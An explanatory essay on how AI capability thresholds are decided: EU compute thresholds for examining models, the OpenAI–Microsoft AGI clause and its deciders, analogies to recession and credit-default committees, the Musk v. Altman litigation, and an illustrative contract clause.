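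Suppose there are 200 general-purpose models on the market, and ten of them have capabilities that should worry a regulator. A computing threshold picks out 20 models, including nine of the ten. The threshold would be a terrible definition of a worrying model, because it would be wrong about 11 of the 20, but it is quite a good way to choose which models to examine. The regulator avoids 180 examinations, clears the 11 harmless models after examining them, and needs another route, such as designation, to catch the one the threshold missed.

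This saving matters because examiners are scarce. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That would be nearly two people per model for 20 models, but only one person for every five or six models if there were 200. Nobody knew how many models would cross the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 had confidence intervals ranging from 25 to 2,007 models.

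Computation also suits this purpose better than most alternatives. A company can know the figure before it trains the model, and large training runs are expensive, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Outsiders can check the figure using the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, perform about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A regulator could compare this result with that of the $6ND$ formula and ask for an explanation if the two differed widely. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported computation. That check could expose a company that had under-reported its computation, but it could also flag an honest company's small, capable model.

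The defence depends on somebody carrying out the examination. According to an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify their computing use and test results. Companies that understate their figures escape examination if nobody checks. If nobody has time to consider rebuttals, the presumption becomes final, and a harmless model stays in the category because of its size.

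The consequences of being selected also have to be modest. A company that the EU selects by mistake has to do extra testing and paperwork, but it can keep selling its model. A licensee whose rights ended at $10^{26}$ operations could lose billions of dollars because its licensor had trained a large but useless model. Two companies could still borrow the EU's approach. They could agree to send any model above a certain amount of computation to an examiner and let either company refer a smaller one, but they would then have to tell the examiner what to look for.

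## Boards, panels and courts as deciders

Two companies that agreed to have a model examined would still have to choose the examiner. OpenAI and Microsoft first relied on OpenAI's board and later announced an outside panel. In 2024, Elon Musk asked a court for a ruling. The table compares these deciders with arbitrators, whom companies often use instead of a court.

| Decider | Interest in the outcome | Access to evidence | Expertise | Speed | Appeal |
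|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The licensor's board | Usually strong | Everything the company has | Its own researchers | Days | A lawsuit over bad faith or breach |
| Expert panel | None, if the appointments are sound | Whatever the contract lets it see | High on facts, low on law | Weeks or months | Narrow on facts, wider on law |
| Arbitrators | None, if the appointments are sound | Can order the parties to produce documents | Depends on whom the parties choose | Months, sometimes years | Very narrow |
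| Court | None | Can compel documents and testimony | Relies on witnesses | Years | Yes, to a higher court |

The board is the fastest and best informed of the four, and the one whose ruling the other side has least reason to trust.

### What a duty of good faith limits

A contract that lets one side's board decide can require the directors to decide in good faith. In Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, this is mainly a duty of honesty. In *DV Realty v. Policemen's Annuity* (2013), investors could remove the manager of a property fund if they determined in good faith that removal was necessary for the fund's best interests. They removed the manager after it repeatedly delivered audited accounts late. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the removal. It considered whether the investors' decision was so unreasonable that only bad faith could explain it, rather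 than deciding for itself whether removal was necessary.

Under a duty like this, OpenAI's directors could not declare AGI while telling one another that their best model was not AGI. But the charter's definition can honestly be read in several ways. In the hypothetical economy used earlier, one system covered 33 per cent of all work measured by hours, but 71 per cent of non-physical work measured by wages. A director who found the second reading more natural would be acting in good faith, even if the money at stake had influenced that judgment. Choosing between two defensible readings would not prove bad faith, though a damaging email might.

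A simple calculation shows how little an interested board's declaration tells anyone else. Suppose an outsider thinks the odds are even that a system meets the definition. A disinterested board would declare AGI 90 per cent of the time if the system met it and 30 per cent of the time if it did not. After a declaration, the outsider's probability should rise to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.3} = 0.75.$$

A board that gains from declaring AGI might do so 95 per cent of the time if the system met the definition and 80 per cent of the time if it did not. For an outsider who thought the system had a 50 per cent chance of meeting the definition, the declaration would raise that probability only to about 54 per cent. Outsiders therefore learn almost nothing from the announcement, even if the directors are sincere and know more than anyone outside the company.

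Musk's lawyers alleged the opposite bias in the *Musk v. Altman complaint* (2024), arguing that OpenAI's board would delay a finding of AGI indefinitely for Microsoft's benefit. They pointed to November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive invited him to lead a new laboratory at Microsoft. By then Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised OpenAI. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, on condition that three directors resign, and Microsoft later gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

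The lawyers also alleged that Altman and Microsoft had handpicked the new directors, but no court has established this. Even without that allegation, the episode shows that if people who dislike a board's decision can get its members replaced, the members have a reason to avoid such decisions, and a duty of good faith cannot remove that reason.

### What the companies disclosed about the panel

When OpenAI announced the expert panel in October 2025, it left out most of what a lawyer would want to know.

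- *Members.* The announcement gave no names, number or qualifications. A panel of economists would probably understand "most economically valuable work" differently from a panel of computer scientists.
- *Appointment.* It did not specify who would choose, pay or replace the members. "Independent" could mean independent of OpenAI or of both companies.
- *Standard.* It contained no definition of AGI and no standard of proof. If the members thought it 70 per cent likely that a system was AGI, they would approve the declaration on a balance of probabilities but reject it if they had to be nearly certain.
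- *Appeal.* It mentioned neither an appeal nor a deadline.

The meaning of "verified" was also unclear. The panel might have had to decide for itself whether the system was AGI, or only whether OpenAI had reasonable grounds for saying so. The second task is much easier and would have left most of the decision with OpenAI's board.

The contract may have settled all this, but the public could not check. Aguilera Briones points out that the documents the companies published in April 2026 do not show whether the panel kept any function. The agreement no longer has an AGI trigger, so the panel presumably has nothing to verify.

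### Experts and arbitrators

American law treats an expert's ruling differently from an arbitrator's. An *arbitrator* works much like a private judge, hearing both sides, interpreting the contract and ordering one party to pay. In an *expert determination*, the parties ask a specialist to settle a particular question of fact, such as the value of a building, and the specialist may simply investigate and report. The expert's answer can be binding, but a court normally decides what the contract means.

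Delaware's courts have drawn this distinction mostly in disputes about accounting. In *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse* (2017), Westinghouse had bought a nuclear construction business under a contract that adjusted the price for changes in working capital. Westinghouse claimed the seller owed it more than $2 billion, largely because the seller's past accounting had been improper. Under the contract, an independent auditor would decide disagreements about the adjustment, acting as an expert and not as an arbitrator. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the auditor's role was narrow and that Westinghouse could not use the process to challenge the seller's historical accounting.

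The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, explained the general distinction in *Penton v. Informa* (2018), and the state's Supreme Court endorsed the Chancery court's approach in *Terrell v. Kiromic* (2023). In *ArchKey v. Mona* (2023), the Court of Chancery decided for itself what the contract's accounting standard required and left the remaining factual questions to an accountant.

For AGI, the distinction would matter most if the contract used a vague definition. Suppose a panel of experts finds that a system outperforms people in jobs that account for 57 per cent of wages but 47 per cent of hours. The experts can settle both figures. But whether "most economically valuable work" refers to wages or hours depends on what the contract means, so either company could take that question to court. The companies would then lose the quick decision they had paid the panel to make.

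Arbitrators could settle both the figures and the meaning, but almost nobody could correct their mistakes. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud, evident bias or arbitrators exceeding their powers, but not for an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that parties relying on that act cannot agree to broader court review. They can, however, agree to an appeal before other arbitrators.

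Two companies can therefore safely leave the decision to experts if their criterion is exact. If it is vague, they need arbitrators or have to accept that a judge may decide much of the question. The phrase "independent expert panel" suggests that OpenAI and Microsoft chose experts, but a court would look at the powers the contract gave the panel as well as its name.

### The committee that dates recessions

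Since 1978, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, has decided when American recessions begin and end. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The members weigh employment, income, spending, industrial production and other figures without a fixed formula. The bureau's president appoints the members, who are academic economists, and in 2020 there were eight.

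The committee waits until statisticians have revised their early estimates, and it has taken between 4 and 21 months to announce a turning point. On 1 December 2008, for example, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed by then, so the ruling came too late to serve as a warning.

Its oddest ruling was that the pandemic downturn of 2020 counted as a recession, although it lasted only two months and the definition requires a decline that "lasts more than a few months". In June 2020 the committee announced that the economy had peaked in February, and it later placed the low point in April. It reasoned that the fall in jobs and production was so deep and widespread that even a brief downturn should count. In describing its method, the bureau now says that an extreme result on depth, spread or duration can partly make up for a weaker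 result on another. The members adjusted the definition to fit their judgement of a case it was not written for.

Waiting proved useful in 2022, when early figures showed output falling for two quarters in a row. Many people treat that as the definition of a recession, but the committee did not declare one, and statisticians later revised the second quarter to slight growth.

Like the committee, an AGI panel could use several indicators and leave doubtful cases open. But the committee works from public statistics and can compare a new downturn with more than thirty earlier ones. An AGI panel would have no earlier AGI to use for comparison, and much of the evidence about an unreleased system belongs to the company that built it. The committee's economists also have little to gain from any particular date, and few payments depend on it.

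A late ruling would cost much more under a licence. If a company pays $100 million a month for a licence until AGI arrives, and a panel rules that it arrived a year ago, the company can demand $1.2 billion back unless the contract bars refunds.

### The committees that rule on defaults

The committees that decide whether a borrower has defaulted are a closer comparison, because money depends on every ruling. In a *credit default swap*, one party pays a regular fee, and the other compensates it if a named company or government defaults. Since 2009, committees set up under the rules of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association have decided whether a default has occurred for the whole market in each region. Before then, two traders with identical contracts could reach different conclusions about the same borrower.

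The criterion is a detailed set of definitions of events such as bankruptcy, failure to pay and certain kinds of restructuring. A full committee has ten banks that deal in the swaps and five investment firms. Many members hold swaps themselves and so have an interest in the outcome, which is why the rules rely on a balance of interests rather than neutral members. Deciding whether a default has occurred takes twelve of the fifteen votes, so the ten banks need at least two investors to agree. If the members can't reach that majority, the question goes to three outside reviewers. Rulings usually take days or weeks, and the committees publish how each member voted.

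The best-known dispute was over Greece. In early 2012 the Greek government was persuading its creditors to exchange their bonds for new ones worth far less, and it had passed a law that would let a majority of bondholders bind the rest. On 1 March the European committee ruled unanimously that no default had yet occurred. Critics thought the banks were protecting themselves, and that the swaps were worthless if they did not pay after losses this large. On 9 March, after Greece used the new law to force the exchange on the remaining creditors, the committee ruled unanimously that the swaps had to pay.

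Setting the payout was another problem, because a swap's payout depends on how far the borrower's bonds have fallen in value, and the exchange had replaced nearly all the old bonds. The payout was roughly right only because the new bonds happened to be trading at about a fifth of their face value. In 2014 the association changed its definitions so that, in similar future cases, traders could use whatever package creditors had received in exchange for the old bond.

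An AGI panel could usefully copy some of the committees' rules, such as publishing votes, requiring a large majority and sending disagreements to outside review. The balance of interests is harder to copy. A bank may be buying protection on one borrower and selling it on another, so it has reason to want consistent rulings, whereas a finding of AGI always benefits the licensor at the licensee's expense. The association could also repair its definitions after Greece and use them in later defaults, which were certain to come, but a licence that ends when AGI arrives leaves no later case in which to use a repaired definition.

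### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

In February 2024 Musk asked the Superior Court in San Francisco to rule that GPT-4 "constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and was therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the same ruling on Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project that his lawyers knew about only from press reports.

Musk's lawyers cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77 per cent on an advanced test for wine waiters. They also cited a paper in which Microsoft researchers called the model an early and "still incomplete" version of AGI. This evidence was weak under the definition the complaint quoted. Beating people at a "wide variety" of valuable tasks, as the lawyers put it, is different from beating them at most valuable work, and exam results show little about whether a system is highly autonomous. Musk was also not a party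 to the licence he wanted the court to interpret.

Musk dropped the case on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing, but kept the right to file again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024). He refiled in federal court that August. The new *Complaint* (2024) listed its request for a declaration last of fifteen claims. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024) reproduces the request. Musk now asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void, and to rule that GPT-4, two later versions and OpenAI's next models were AGI only if the licence was valid.

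No court made that ruling. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, because emails exchanged over several years did not amount to one. Courthouse News reports that she let a claim based on an implied contract continue. By the trial in spring 2026, the main question was whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) lists Musk's demands, including up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

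AGI was in the background because OpenAI's mission mentions it, but the court did not try to define it. According to The Information, the judge reassured jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. OpenAI (2025) described AGI in two ways in its April 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It first called AGI "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", and a few pages later described systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. Unlike the charter and the Microsoft contract, neither description required the system to be highly autonomous.

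On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Because it found the suit late, the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, whether Microsoft had helped.

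International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. All three fell before OpenAI released GPT-4, the supposed AGI, in March 2023, so the events that decided the case came before that release. Musk said he would appeal.

Nearly 27 months passed between Musk's first complaint and the verdict, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in the meantime. A suit between Microsoft and OpenAI over a declaration of AGI would have been more likely to produce a ruling, because each would have had rights under the licence. But a judge could still have decided it on narrower grounds, such as whether the board had followed the agreed procedure. Courts are much better at extracting evidence. Musk's lawsuit failed, but it made public the 2019 contract and its definition of AGI, which no panel or board had done.

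### Five questions about who controls a definition

In a June 2026 paper that also scores rival definitions of AGI, Aguilera Briones proposes a separate *governance audit* of the arrangements around a definition. The audit produces no score. An author with a stake in a definition may still write a good one, so Aguilera Briones recommends recording the facts and letting readers judge. The audit's five questions have these answers for the October 2025 panel.

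- *Who wrote the definition?* OpenAI, at least in 2019. The companies did not publish the definition in force in 2025.
- *Who gains from the verdict?* OpenAI from a finding of AGI, and Microsoft from a delay.
- *Who certifies that a system qualifies?* The panel, but only after OpenAI had declared AGI.
- *Who can check the result or appeal?* The panel was itself an outside check on OpenAI. The companies announced no further appeal, and the public had no way to bring one.
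- *Who may revise the definition?* The two companies could change anything by agreement, and within six months they had removed the panel's apparent purpose.

Aguilera Briones credits the panel with more outside checking than the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, under which each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic does publish a log of policy changes and says it aims to have outsiders review its decisions. Aguilera Briones's main objection to all these arrangements is that the people affected by a threshold have no part in certifying results or revising the rules. Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate when the AGI clause no longer suited them, but a government that had copied their definition into law would have had no say in the renegotiation.

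The audit is a useful checklist, but none of its five questions directly concerns how much evidence the decider can see or how long a ruling takes. A fully independent panel could do well on all five even if it had to rely on a slide presentation from OpenAI.

Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the audit and the paper's scores are one person's work, that neither has been independently tested, and that no institution has adopted the audit. The author also discloses a professional interest in the audit's success, because it supports a wider research programme on how states can keep control over the algorithms they use.

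### An illustrative clause

The following clause illustrates how two companies could combine these lessons. It is not a recommended contract, and a real one would need to define many of its terms.

1. *Criterion.* The licensee's rights to new models end when one of the licensor's systems can do at least 60 per cent of the work in Schedule A, weighted by hours worked in 2025, without supervision, as well as the median person paid to do it and at no greater cost.
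2. *Tests.* A tester whom both companies approve draws 400 new tasks from that work in proportion to the hours, and 260 successes count as proof unless a company shows that the test was unfair.
3. *Decider.* Three arbitrators rule on whether the system meets line 1 and on what line 1 means. Each company names one, those two choose the chair, and all three must have had no financial tie to either company for five years.
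4. *Deadline.* Either company may request a ruling once a year. The licensor must then submit its most capable system, and the arbitrators must rule within 120 days, or the rights continue.
5. *Appeal.* Either company may appeal within 30 days to three new arbitrators, who may reverse a ruling only for a clear error or a conflict of interest.
6. *Fallback date.* The rights end on 31 December 2032 if no ruling has ended them earlier. A ruling never requires refunds.

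The pass mark in line 2 is above 60 per cent to protect the licensee from a lucky result. If the tasks are independent, a system that could do exactly 60 per cent of the work would reach 260 successes about 2 per cent of the time, while one that could do 70 per cent would reach that number almost 99 per cent of the time.

| Line | Objection it answers | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The decider has nothing to apply, or can choose between wages and hours | Schedule A describes the work of 2025, and some new kind of system may not fit it |
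| Tests | The licensor marks its own work or trains its model on the questions | The licensor can still train for similar tasks |
| Decider | The company that gains makes the ruling, or experts cannot interpret the contract | Each company's nominee may favour it, which leaves the chair to decide |
| Deadline | Only the licensor can start the process, or a ruling takes years | The licensor may hide its best system |
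| Appeal | One mistaken ruling ends the licence | The second group can also be mistaken |
| Fallback date | The dispute never ends, or too much depends on one ruling | The date has no connection with what any system can do |

Line 3 may be the hardest to carry out because many people who understand frontier AI systems have worked for a leading laboratory, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. A longer ban on financial ties would make the arbitrators more independent but leave fewer qualified candidates. The companies could accept generalist arbitrators, who would rely on the tester for technical knowledge as a judge relies on expert witnesses.

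The clause also does not address the danger that Musk's lawyers described. If the licensor depends on the licensee for money and computers, neither company may want a ruling, and both can wait until 2032 without requesting one. Giving a third party, such as OpenAI's nonprofit foundation or a state attorney general, the right to request a ruling would solve this, but both companies would have to agree to let an outsider end a deal that suited them.
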